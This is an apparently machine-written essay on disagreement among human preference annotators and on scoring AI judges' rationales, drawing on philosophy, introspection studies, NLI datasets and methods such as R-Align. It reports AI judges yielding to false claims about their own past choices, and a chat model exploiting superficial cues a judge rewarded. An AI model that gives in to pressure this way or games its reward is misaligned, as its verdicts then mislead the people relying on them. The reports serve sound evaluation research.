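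Two other ways to avoid the proof's conclusion look less promising. Expressivists treat "Response 1 is better" as the expression of an attitude, which is neither true nor false. Kölbel replies that either such attitudes can't contradict one another, so there is no disagreement, or enough logic applies to them that he can rebuild the proof without the word "true". Crispin Wright's proposal uses a logic in which one can deny that both people are free of error without asserting that one of them has erred, but Kölbel thinks this offers little comfort to either person.

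David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) takes a position between pure realism and pure relativism. Hume thought some judgments of taste are better than others, and he found the standard in the joint verdict of good critics, people with practice, delicate perception and freedom from prejudice. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men praise a wine, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Each man had noticed something real that the others missed. Yet Hume allowed that good critics may differ blamelessly because of temperament, age or country, as when a young man prefers Ovid and an older one Tacitus.

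On Hume's view, a developer could reduce the disagreement between Ann and Ben by choosing practised and unprejudiced annotators, but some of it would remain. *Of the Standard of Taste* gives no method for predicting which part will remain, and a developer who chooses the annotators risks determining the answer through that choice.

*The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used cases of faultless disagreement as evidence both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism, so the theory is unsettled. But the first premise requires only that some disagreements be faultless, which is plausible for pairs where the preference depends on length, format or tone. Only a strict realist has to reject the premise, and even a strict realist has no way to tell the developer whether Ann or Ben is wrong. Annotators also don't have to use special words like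 "tasty" for the premise to apply. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, argues against the common assumption that faultless disagreement depends on a special kind of predicate.

Kölbel adds that a dispute about taste can still involve a mistake. If Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, a photograph may change his mind. Similarly, an annotator who skimmed Response 1 may change their verdict after reading it carefully.

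### Reasons that count without being decisive

The second premise is harder to defend, because it treats every correct reason as decisive, and most reasons are not. Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* if it counts in favour of something but other reasons can outweigh it. A restaurant's high prices are a reason not to eat there, even when other reasons make it right to go.

Ann marked the length of Response 1 as suitable, but she might still admit that 356 words take longer to read than 53. Ben already accepts that Response 1 covers the material. Suppose they agree that Response 1 leads by 2 points on coverage and trails by 3 on reading time, but each weights the two considerations differently. The numbers are invented.

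Ann: 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, so Response 1 is better.

Ben: 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5, so Response 2 is better.

The annotators accept the same two reasons but reach opposite verdicts. A rationale that cites the reading time is correct but incomplete, since Ann can agree with all of it and still vote for Response 1.

Ben and Cem could differ in the same way while voting alike. Perhaps both would agree that Response 1 is a little long and leaves something out, with Ben caring mostly about the length and Cem about the omission. Both reasons would then be sound. But in the answers they actually gave, Ben thinks Response 1 covers what the asker needs and Cem thinks it doesn't. If they have the same need in mind, they can't both be right, however they weigh length against completeness.

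Datasets of human explanations often leave out how competing evidence was weighed. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) points out that a film review can contain both praise and criticism, so its overall label often depends on one outweighing the other. Yet researchers often ask annotators to highlight only the words that support the label. An annotator who has to justify a preference in a sentence or two may likewise give the deciding reason and leave out the reasons on the other side.

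So the argument doesn't rule out correct reasons, but it gives some support to the view that there is no single correct way to weigh them. "Response 1 takes much longer to read" can be true and relevant for everyone. Ann and Ben disagree about whether the reading time matters more than the response's coverage. If they can weigh the two differently without either being mistaken, no rationale can show both of them that one weighing is right.

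A rationale that lists reasons without weighing them can fairly be faulted for explaining nothing, since the same list would fit either verdict. A rationale could instead state whose weighing it assumes. For example, it could say that Response 2 is better for someone who wants a quick answer because it takes far less time to read, and Ann could accept that too.

### When a response contains a plain error

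Suppose Response 1 had also stated that silver never tarnishes. This is false whatever Ann's tastes are, so a rationale that praised Response 1 for its accuracy would be wrong for everyone. How much the error matters could still vary, because it might not outweigh a long list of other considerations.

Now suppose the prompt had been "Does silver tarnish?", with Response 1 answering no and Response 2 answering yes. Response 1's error is decisive for almost any purpose someone could have in asking. A vote for Response 1 is a mistake, so the first premise doesn't apply. One reason should convince every careful reader, as the second premise requires. Correct rationales for this pair could differ in wording and detail, but they would all have to mention the error. Only a minority of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues labelled involved errors, and many of those errors may have been less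 central than this one.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes sorting tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. It treats disagreement as noise to resolve at the objective end and as signal to preserve at the subjective end. This works for a task that involves one kind of judgment. But a single preference pair can involve both a factual error, such as a false statement about silver, and a debatable matter, such as length, so the scale seems more useful for sorting the separate reasons in a rationale than for sorting whole pairs.

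### Whether stated reasons can serve as the standard

If there is no single right way to weigh the considerations, a developer may use whatever rationales the annotators wrote as the reference. It is easier to measure whether a rationale matches a reference than whether it is acceptable. Deferring to the people who made the choice is also appealing, but people are often poor at explaining their own choices.

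The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by in shops which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. No one mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked directly. Position also influenced choices in a similar study of nightgowns with 378 people.

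Similar effects may influence annotators who compare two responses on a screen. Developers can randomise which response appears first, so that a preference for one position does not systematically favour one model. This does not correct the rationales, because an annotator swayed by position would still write about the content.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version liked him less and also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and claimed that these traits had made them like him less. An annotator who dislikes a response overall could likewise find fault with its headings and then cite them as the reason.

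Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked why they chose something work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would, rather than remembering the actual cause. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had people read the file of a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee, and asked readers how each had affected their judgments. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect a judgment.

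| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had shaped their judgments of intelligence, but outsiders knew it just as well (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). On the other three judgments, the readers' reports bore little relation to the true effects but resembled the outsiders' guesses. If preference annotators behave like this, a judge trained to match their reasons would learn a shared theory of why people prefer one response to another, which may differ from the actual causes of their preferences.

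There are good reasons not to take this too far. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they say they predicted the effects poorly. They also concede that shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they have not shown that people could never report accurately. Each shopper saw only one arrangement, so no individual could see the effect, which appeared only in the totals. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study has misled later sceptics because it concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. This argument may defend introspection, but it is little help to a developer who wants to know what caused the verdict.

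The theory also allows for accurate reports when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. The difference between 356 words and 53 is both, so Ben's account of his own reasons may well be true.

#### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, separated a choice from its explanation more directly. They showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, according to the research group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), a second card with the other face was hidden behind the first, so the experimenter could hand over the face the participant had rejected. Participants then explained why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A digest from the British Psychological Society reports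 that the researchers compared explanations on emotional engagement, detail and confidence.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented this effect, choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Critics have asked whether participants miss the swap or notice it and keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants were afraid to speak up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) reopened the question by measuring participants' pupils for signs that they had noticed the swap without reporting it.

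*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference annotation. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. On four of those trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and they then justified choosing it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The next page showed them an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and they praised it as specific and accurate.

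| What the justification drew on | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant objected to the swap | 9% |
| The response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped-in response | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

The breakdown of people's justifications is less alarming than their failure to object to 91% of the swaps. In over a third of cases, people defended the response they had actually chosen, so they remembered something about it. They clearly made up reasons from the wrong text in only about a fifth of cases. The generic justifications are a different problem, because they would fit either response and give a judge almost nothing to match.

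Wu's participants saw only one response while they wrote, whereas professional annotation platforms often keep both on screen, which should make a swap easier to spot. AI raters also sorted most of the justifications, with manual checks. The experiment shows that people can write a normal-looking justification for a choice they didn't make, so a rationale's fluency is poor evidence that it is faithful. It doesn't show that people invent their reasons when there is no swap.

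Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 language models that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. When Wu removed the reasoning from the first answer, leaving only the verdict, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, Wu reported each model's choice correctly but told the model to reconsider because the other response was much better. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

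#### Do stated reasons predict verdicts?

If experts' stated reasons captured how they judge, a model given those reasons should predict their scores better. Lin and colleagues tested this with nine experts who scored business proposals. They edited a language model to imitate each expert, first with only the expert's background and then with the expert's stated criteria as well. The criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one and made no difference for one. Adding the experts' reasoning about example proposals produced the same tally. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is hard to put into words, and that criteria written after the scoring may be rationalisation. The editing method may also work poorly with longer descriptions, so the result is only modest evidence against the experts' accounts.

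Annotators may give some verdicts without a settled preference that a rationale could report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) places annotators' answers on a spectrum from genuine preferences to answers given without any real opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. If someone answered more or less at random, a faithful rationale would be "no particular reason", which few annotators are likely to write.

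Tan concludes that researchers shouldn't assume human explanations are ground truth, and notes that people can also explain wrong labels. But a reason can be good even when it poorly reports what caused the choice. Even if Ben chose Response 2 because it was on the right, 356 words about necklaces might still be more than most people want to read. His stated reason is weak evidence of why he chose Response 2, but reasonable evidence of what he is willing to defend, especially if he still defends it when he sees it again without his name on it.

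## Annotators who agree on the verdict for different reasons

If only Ben and Cem had compared the necklace responses, Response 2 would have won unanimously, and neither the majority label nor the label distribution would have shown any disagreement. A developer who wanted a reference rationale would still have had to choose between "far too long" and "misses what the asker needs".

The choice matters because the two reasons lead to different verdicts on other pairs. If someone shortened Response 1 without losing any content, Ben would probably switch to it and Cem would stay with Response 2. A judge that had learned Ben's reason would agree with one that had learned Cem's on the original pair but disagree on the edited one. Researchers use the term "within-label variation" when annotators give the same label for different reasons.

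### Four combinations of label and reason

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral toward it.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had annotators judge 225 hypotheses twice, first against the caption of a photograph and later against the photograph itself. Five people judged each hypothesis and explained their label each time. The researchers compared each person's two explanations and counted two reasons as the same if they relied on the same consideration, even if the wording differed.

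| Label | Reason | One annotator's two judgments | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Neutral both times, because nothing shows how old the girl is | 234 |
| Same | Different | Contradiction both times, first because the girl is playing and not learning a new program, then because her parents are not in the picture | 157 |
| Different | Same | Neutral, then contradiction, both times because nothing shows whether the scene is in Colorado | 14 |
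| Different | Different | Neutral because the balloon ride might be a city tour, then contradiction because it is not one | 414 |

The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, some of which were too brief or generic to classify. When annotators kept their label, they changed their reason about 40% of the time (157 of 391). When they changed their label, they kept their reason about 3% of the time (14 of 428). In the Colorado example, the label seems to have changed because the annotator began using the labels differently, with "neutral" meaning that something could be true and "contradiction" meaning that it lacked evidence.

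These figures describe one person judging two kinds of evidence, and a photograph provides reasons that a caption does not. They also cover only the 170 hypotheses on which the amount or make-up of the disagreement changed between caption and photograph. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often two people who see the same thing and choose the same label would give different reasons. It does show that even one person can choose the same label twice for different reasons.

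### How often people agree for different reasons

The best-known source on differences between people is LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 NLI items from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023). At least ten annotators labelled each item and explained their labels, which produced 1,415 explanations. Sixteen items, or about 13%, showed within-label variation, meaning that annotators chose the same label for different reasons.

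In the premise of one of these items, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead. The hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. Another chose contradiction because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. They chose the same label even though only the first annotator assumed that both sentences were about the same season.

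Annotators who choose the same label can also be answering different questions. Another premise states that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of that stance. One annotator doubted the size of the following and chose neutral partly because "most pundits" might mean two out of three. Another doubted its cause and chose neutral because the following might have nothing to do with air strikes. Differences over which question the hypothesis raises contributed to variation in 28 of the 122 items, although in many of those the labels differed too. The necklace prompt also leaves annotators to choose which question to answer.

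Jiang and colleagues chose 110 of their items because earlier annotators had disagreed about the label, so the 13% may not hold for ordinary items. They also counted only very different explanations, which focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

An earlier paper on the same dataset, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation*, compared the words that annotators highlighted as most relevant. Agreement on the highlights (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.22 across all annotators of an item and was only slightly higher, at 0.25 to 0.31, among those who chose the same label. Some of the mismatch is noise, because the interface let people drag across whole clauses when they meant a few words. Annotators who highlighted the same words could also disagree on the label. In one item, three annotators highlighted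 only "metaphor" and "simile" but chose three different labels, because they had different ideas of how similes and metaphors are related.

#### Sorting explanations by type

Reading explanations one by one and deciding whether they differ is slow and hard to repeat. *LiTEx* (2025) offers a taxonomy with eight types of explanation. Six rely on the two sentences themselves:

- whether they refer to the same person or thing
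- a change in sentence structure that preserves the meaning
- the meanings of words
- what a sentence implies without stating it
- a detail in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't mention
- a logical conflict

The other two rely on knowledge of the world. One covers everyday facts, such as fire being hot, and the other covers norms and likely inferences, such as white being the wrong colour for a funeral.

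A trained annotator applied the taxonomy to 1,002 items from e-SNLI, a dataset with three written explanations per item. In 613 of them (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one type. The share was highest for entailment, at 78%, and lowest for neutral, at about 48%. A neutral label often has one obvious explanation, that the premise doesn't mention something. The people who wrote the explanations were given the label and had to justify it, so they may have defended labels they would not have chosen. The researchers also split some long explanations into parts, so a few items may have two types only because one person's explanation was split.

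Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same taxonomy to LiveNLI and to VariErr, the dataset whose annotators later judged their own explanations. In both datasets, people explained labels they had chosen themselves. The researchers measured how often four annotators in each dataset used the same type of reasoning.

Four annotators form six pairs, and an item's score is the share of those pairs whose explanations have the same type. If three annotators use one type and the fourth uses another, three of the six pairs match and the score is 0.5. If two use one type and two use another, two pairs match and the score is 0.33. The table gives the average score, grouped by how the annotators split over the label.

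| Split over the label | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three to one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two to two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, about a quarter of annotator pairs in VariErr and well over a third in LiveNLI gave different types of explanation. The LiveNLI result is more surprising because unanimous items scored only 0.08 higher than items where the annotators had used all three labels, so agreement on the label is weak evidence that annotators reasoned alike. But only about 25 LiveNLI items were unanimous, and the scores are not corrected for chance.

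In one LiveNLI item, three annotators chose the same label for two different reasons. The premise describes an author who began with hunches about what goes wrong in the management of agencies, and the hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators chose contradiction because an author who knows the subject or has evidence would probably have realistic hunches. A third chose contradiction only because the text had not called the hunches unrealistic. The fourth gave much the same reason as the third, that the text contains no information on the point, but chose neutral.

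Hong and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, to measure agreement on the type of reasoning when two annotators had chosen the same label, and agreement on the label when two annotators had used the same type of reasoning. Agreement on the label was higher in both datasets. Annotators who reasoned alike usually chose the same label, but they also often reached the same label through different types of reasoning.

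This asymmetry probably comes partly from the taxonomy. Annotators have more ways to differ with eight types than with three labels, and some types almost imply a label. For example, someone who writes that the premise doesn't mention a detail will nearly always have chosen neutral. Annotators' habits also contribute. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that VariErr's annotators differ even in which labels they favour.

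#### When two reasons count as different

By one method, annotators gave different reasons for the same label on 13% of LiveNLI items. By the other, 38% of annotator pairs gave different reasons on items with a unanimous label. These figures are not directly comparable because one counts items and the other counts pairs, and the methods also have different standards for what counts as a different reason. In another LiveNLI item, the premise and hypothesis give different phone numbers for a government lawyer. Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the numbers do not match and the other because the lawyer can be reached at a different number. The taxonomy puts the first explanation under logical conflict and the second under word meaning, although few readers would call these different reasons.

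The taxonomy can also miss real differences, because two people who both appeal to common knowledge can have different facts in mind. A developer may do better to ask whether the two reasons would ever lead to different verdicts. Ben's and Cem's reasons would if Response 1 were shortened, but it is hard to think of a case where the two explanations of the phone number would.

It also matters whether the reasons are compatible. The girl in the photograph can be playing without her parents, so one rationale could mention both facts. The two readings of the winter item are harder to combine, because one depends on the sentences being about the same season and the other does not. If Ben and Cem have the same need in mind, their reasons contradict each other, so a reference rationale could not consistently include both.

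Language models may produce less of this variety than people do. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain labels for the Stephanopoulos item, its explanations dealt only with the size of the following, not its cause. This is only one item, and GPT-3 is an old model. In *LiTEx*, GPT-4o's explanations came somewhat closer to human ones when it was given the eight types with examples, and the average similarity in meaning rose from 0.556 to 0.608. Showing it which words to focus on made almost no difference.

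### Lawyers who disagree about the relevant facts

NLI items are short and most of the annotators were not experts, so trained professionals might be more likely to agree on their reasons. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Dissonance to Insights* with two specialists in human rights law. The specialists read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, predicted whether the court would find a violation of each article the applicant had invoked, and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. This produced 76 combinations of case and article.

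Kappa for the highlighted words averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. One lawyer highlighted an average of 485 words per combination and the other 373, which accounts for some of the mismatch. Agreement was significantly lower on the right to a fair trial, an article with many parts, where the lawyers did not know which part the applicant had relied on. It was also lower for secondary allegations that the court's database had omitted. The researchers conclude that missing information about the allegations was the main source of disagreement, so more detailed instructions could reduce it.

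Disagreement about the outcome did not explain the low scores. The lawyers agreed more about the relevant facts in cases where the court's judges had split, possibly because later rulings had settled the law by the time the lawyers read the cases. A second result is unreliable. The researchers report that the lawyers also agreed more when they predicted different outcomes, which would suggest that the same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts, but the paper's description of how it coded this variable implies the reverse. Highlights are also limited because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, two lawyers can mark the same fact for different reasons.

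The study also compared the lawyers with models that predict outcomes. The models' kappa with either lawyer was only about 0.09 to 0.12, and more accurate models did not match the lawyers noticeably better. The models may have been right for the wrong reasons, as the researchers suggest. Still, the fair comparison is with the two lawyers' kappa with each other, which was 0.24, not with perfect agreement.

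Later work suggests that experts may find it easier to agree on whether a reason is good than on which reasons to give. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, had legal experts judge passages that two computer methods had extracted from cases from the same court. In a training round, the experts' alpha on whether each passage supported the finding of a violation was 0.73 for one method and 0.53 for the other. Both are well above 0.24, but the tasks and statistics differ. Many of the passages were also easy to reject because they were fragments, such as a date or half a clause. The experts accepted only 21 of the 329 passages.

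Some legal datasets don't record such differences. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) had legal experts discuss their rationales until they agreed on a single set. It acknowledges that this may have hidden genuine variation, since lawyers can assess the same facts differently. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) suggests that judges' different legal traditions and cultural backgrounds may cause split votes at the European court, and it expects careless voting to be insignificant there.

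### Whether preference verdicts behave the same way

Annotators who give the same preference verdict probably differ in their reasons at least as much as annotators who give the same NLI label. NLI annotators answer one fairly narrow question, whereas annotators who compare two AI responses may consider accuracy, length, tone and format. They also have few verdicts to choose from, so they can easily choose the same one for different reasons.

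Suppose Ben always picks the response with the better length and Cem always picks the one with the better coverage. If the same response is better on both in 80% of pairs, Ben and Cem will agree on 80% of pairs without sharing a reason. If each of them also picks the first response half the time, their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which looks like respectable agreement. A judge trained only on the pairs where they agree could learn either rule or some mixture, and we couldn't tell which from those labels.

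Giving different labels for the same reason was the rarest combination in the photograph study, but it may be much more common in preference data. In NLI, a reason usually supports one label. In a preference comparison, Ann and Ben can accept the same reasons but weigh them differently. One annotator can even count length in a response's favor while another counts it against the response. Those two annotators share a reason if it is recorded as "length" but not if it is recorded as "too long", so any measure of overlap has to record the direction as well as the topic.

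Direct evidence from preference data is limited. HelpSteer3-Preference is relevant because its annotators had to justify every choice. Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for keywords linked to qualities such as correctness. They found words about correctness in 62.4% of the justifications for science and mathematics prompts and in 55.1% of those for code. Justifications for code also mentioned complexity more often, probably because the guidelines told annotators to consider coding style and readability.

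These counts show which reasons are common across the dataset, but not whether annotators of the same pair gave the same reason. If half of all justifications mention correctness, every annotator may have mentioned it on the same half of the pairs, or half of the annotators may have mentioned it on every pair while the other half never did. A keyword also doesn't show which response the annotator thought was correct, or how much correctness mattered to the verdict.

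*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) comes closer to the question. Its annotators compared responses and picked a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. The researchers found a link between the reason picked and agreement on the verdict, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The test appears to compare how often people agreed under each reason, which would not give the share of agreeing annotators who picked the same one. A fixed list would also inflate that share, because "more helpful" could cover both Ben's complaint and Cem's.

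Free-text justifications avoid this problem, but they can be generic, as many were in Wu's experiment. Two annotators who both write "good response" may have different reasons. Three to five justifications per pair, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, may also miss some reasons. In LiveNLI, the variety of words in the explanations for a label stopped growing after about five explanations, though people can use the same words to give different reasons.

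## A rationale that explains the majority verdict

Most developers who score rationales want one text that explains why the majority's choice is the better response. They want to catch judges that reach the right verdict for a poor reason, as in the frozen presenter example.

### What happens to rationales under outcome-only training

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3-Preference (74.7% and 74.1%). They used each judge to train a copy of the same small chat model. The reward rose in both runs, but the copy trained with RRM-32B became much worse on outside tests, while the other kept improving. When RRM-32B chose the right response on HelpSteer3-Preference, its rationale failed to match the reference 59% of the time, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues suggest that the chat model learned to produce the superficial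 features that RRM-32B rewarded. The comparison covers only two judges, which also differ in size and training. Still, the judges' accuracy did not predict which one would make the chat model worse.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang and colleagues found that a judge's rationales got worse during outcome-only training. They had another model check each of the judge's reasons for seven kinds of flaw. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after. The judge also gave more reasons that were too vague to check against the responses. The researchers' explanation is that careful checking takes effort and adds little reward when a simple cue usually leads to the same verdict.

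One of the seven flaws is a reason that concerns only format, length or tone. Ben's reason for preferring Response 2, "far too long", is flawed by this definition, even though verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues studied.

### Scoring the match with annotators' reasons

Binghai Wang and colleagues measure how many of the annotators' reasons a judge gives, in four steps:

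1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' written comments on a pair into separate points.
2. The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives a verdict.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 (missing, contradicted or vague) to 1 (fully made). A reason on either list can belong to only one match, so the judge can't cover four points with one broad remark.
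4. The score for the pair is the highest total that any set of matches can reach, divided by the number of points the annotators made.

The average over N pairs is the judge's rationale consistency:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / H_k)

Here S_k is the highest total for pair k, and H_k is the number of annotators' points.

In one pair, a user wants advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotators' comments contain four points. Response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. The annotators preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. The larger model, o3, made three of the four points and scored 0.75. The smaller model, o3-mini, scored 0. It praised B's emoji and its heading, which gave the length as fewer than 100 characters, but didn't count the characters in either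 response.

Three of those four points are easy to check, but the objection to hashtags rests more on convention. One point also counts against the winner, and the list doesn't show how much each fault mattered.

On 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, the best of 19 recent models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. The choice of matching model made little difference, since scores from a weaker and a stronger model were almost perfectly correlated.

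For training, the researchers multiply two scores:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 or 0, so a wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons. The rationale score also depends on the order of the judge's reasons. For each reason that matches an annotators' point, the researchers calculate the fraction of the judge's reasons so far, including that one, that match. They add these fractions and divide by the number of annotators' points. Suppose the annotators made two points. A judge that lists both and then adds an unmatched reason scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If the unmatched reason comes first, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.58. When the researchers tried rewarding the rationale alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

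| Rationale consistency on | Before training | After outcome-only training | After training with the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The large improvement is on HelpSteer3-Preference, which also supplied the training data. On creative writing, which different annotators labeled, the combined reward prevented a decline but produced very little improvement.

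The combined reward also produced more accurate judges than outcome-only training. It raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on the benchmark RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. A 14-billion-parameter judge gained 3 points on the first and 9 on the second. A chat model trained with the larger judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a test of open-ended prompts, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the outcome-only judge. On the test's hard prompts, the gain was only about 2 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

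### Checking for the deciding reason

*R-Align* uses a coarser test. For each pair there is one reference rationale, and a second model, the meta-judge, picks out the factors that decided the verdict in it, such as a calculation error. The meta-judge then checks whether the judge's rationale names those factors, and answers yes or no. Lai and colleagues call a right verdict with a failed rationale "spurious correctness" and measure its rate as

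S-Corr = (right verdicts whose rationale fails the check) / (all right verdicts)

Qwen3-14B chose the right response on 74.1% of HelpSteer3-Preference pairs, but its rationale did not match in 40.0% of those correct verdicts (its S-Corr). It therefore gave both the right verdict and a matching rationale on only 44.5% of pairs.

In R-Align training, the judge earns a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the rationale passes. The table compares this with outcome-only training on three datasets. RewardBench2 pairs a good response with worse ones, and PPE-Preference consists of human votes. The last column gives a small chat model's average score on eight tests after training with each judge. Before this training, it scored 53.9.

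| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, RewardBench2 | S-Corr, PPE-Preference | Chat model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 61.7 |
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% | 57.6 |
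| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% | 59.7 |

Outcome-only training made the larger judge's rationales clearly worse but hardly changed the smaller one's, so the decline isn't inevitable. R-Align improved the rationales of both. It also raised the chat model's average score by about 2 points over outcome-only training, mostly through better scores on open-ended chat. Some scores fell, including the chat model's score on a test of following precise instructions, which dropped from 30.3 to 26.9 with the smaller judge.

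The share of pairs with both a right verdict and a matching rationale predicted the chat model's performance much better than accuracy did. On HelpSteer3-Preference the correlations were 0.95 and 0.37. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same model.

### Making one reference from several annotators

Both methods use comments from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset whose filtering had already removed most of the disagreement between annotators. Zhilin Wang and colleagues keep three scores for each pair, which can be at most two points apart. The scale has no zero, so the scores can favour different responses only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then one third or minus one third, which rounds to a tie, and Wang and colleagues leave ties out when they train reward models. In every pair with a winner, therefore, all three remaining annotators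 chose that winner.

With only Ann, Ben and Cem as annotators, the necklace pair would have become a tie or been dropped from the dataset. If a fourth annotator had sided with Ben and Cem, the pair could have stayed in with Response 2 as the winner, but without Ann's vote. The annotators whose votes remain in the data agree on the verdict and can differ only in their reasons.

#### Ignoring conflicts

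Binghai Wang and colleagues handle those differences in the prompt they give GPT-5 for splitting the comments. GPT-5 must keep specific points about problems, drop vague or subjective remarks, merge duplicates and ignore conflicting statements. It must not evaluate the responses itself.

Applying the conflict rule to the necklace pair by hand leaves no claims. Ben says Response 1 is far too long, but Ann and Cem say its length is suitable, so the rule removes the claims about length. Cem says it misses what the asker needs, but Ann and Ben say it doesn't, so the rule also removes the claims about coverage. Leaving Ann out doesn't change the result, because Ben and Cem disagree about both length and coverage. The prompt allows an empty list, but the consistency formula would then divide by zero. The researchers' test set avoids this because it includes only pairs with three to seven points.

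The result also depends on which rule GPT-5 applies first. If it starts by keeping only problems, it discards the favourable remarks before they can conflict with either complaint. The reference then includes both complaints, that Response 1 is too long and that it is incomplete, although none of the three annotators believes both.

The conflict rule can also remove disputes that have a correct answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One annotator complained that Response 1 didn't say the name was wrong, although it begins "Geoffrey Howe, not Geoffrey Hurd". GPT-5 discarded a favourable comment about naming the right person because it conflicted with this complaint, and the complaint isn't on the final list either.

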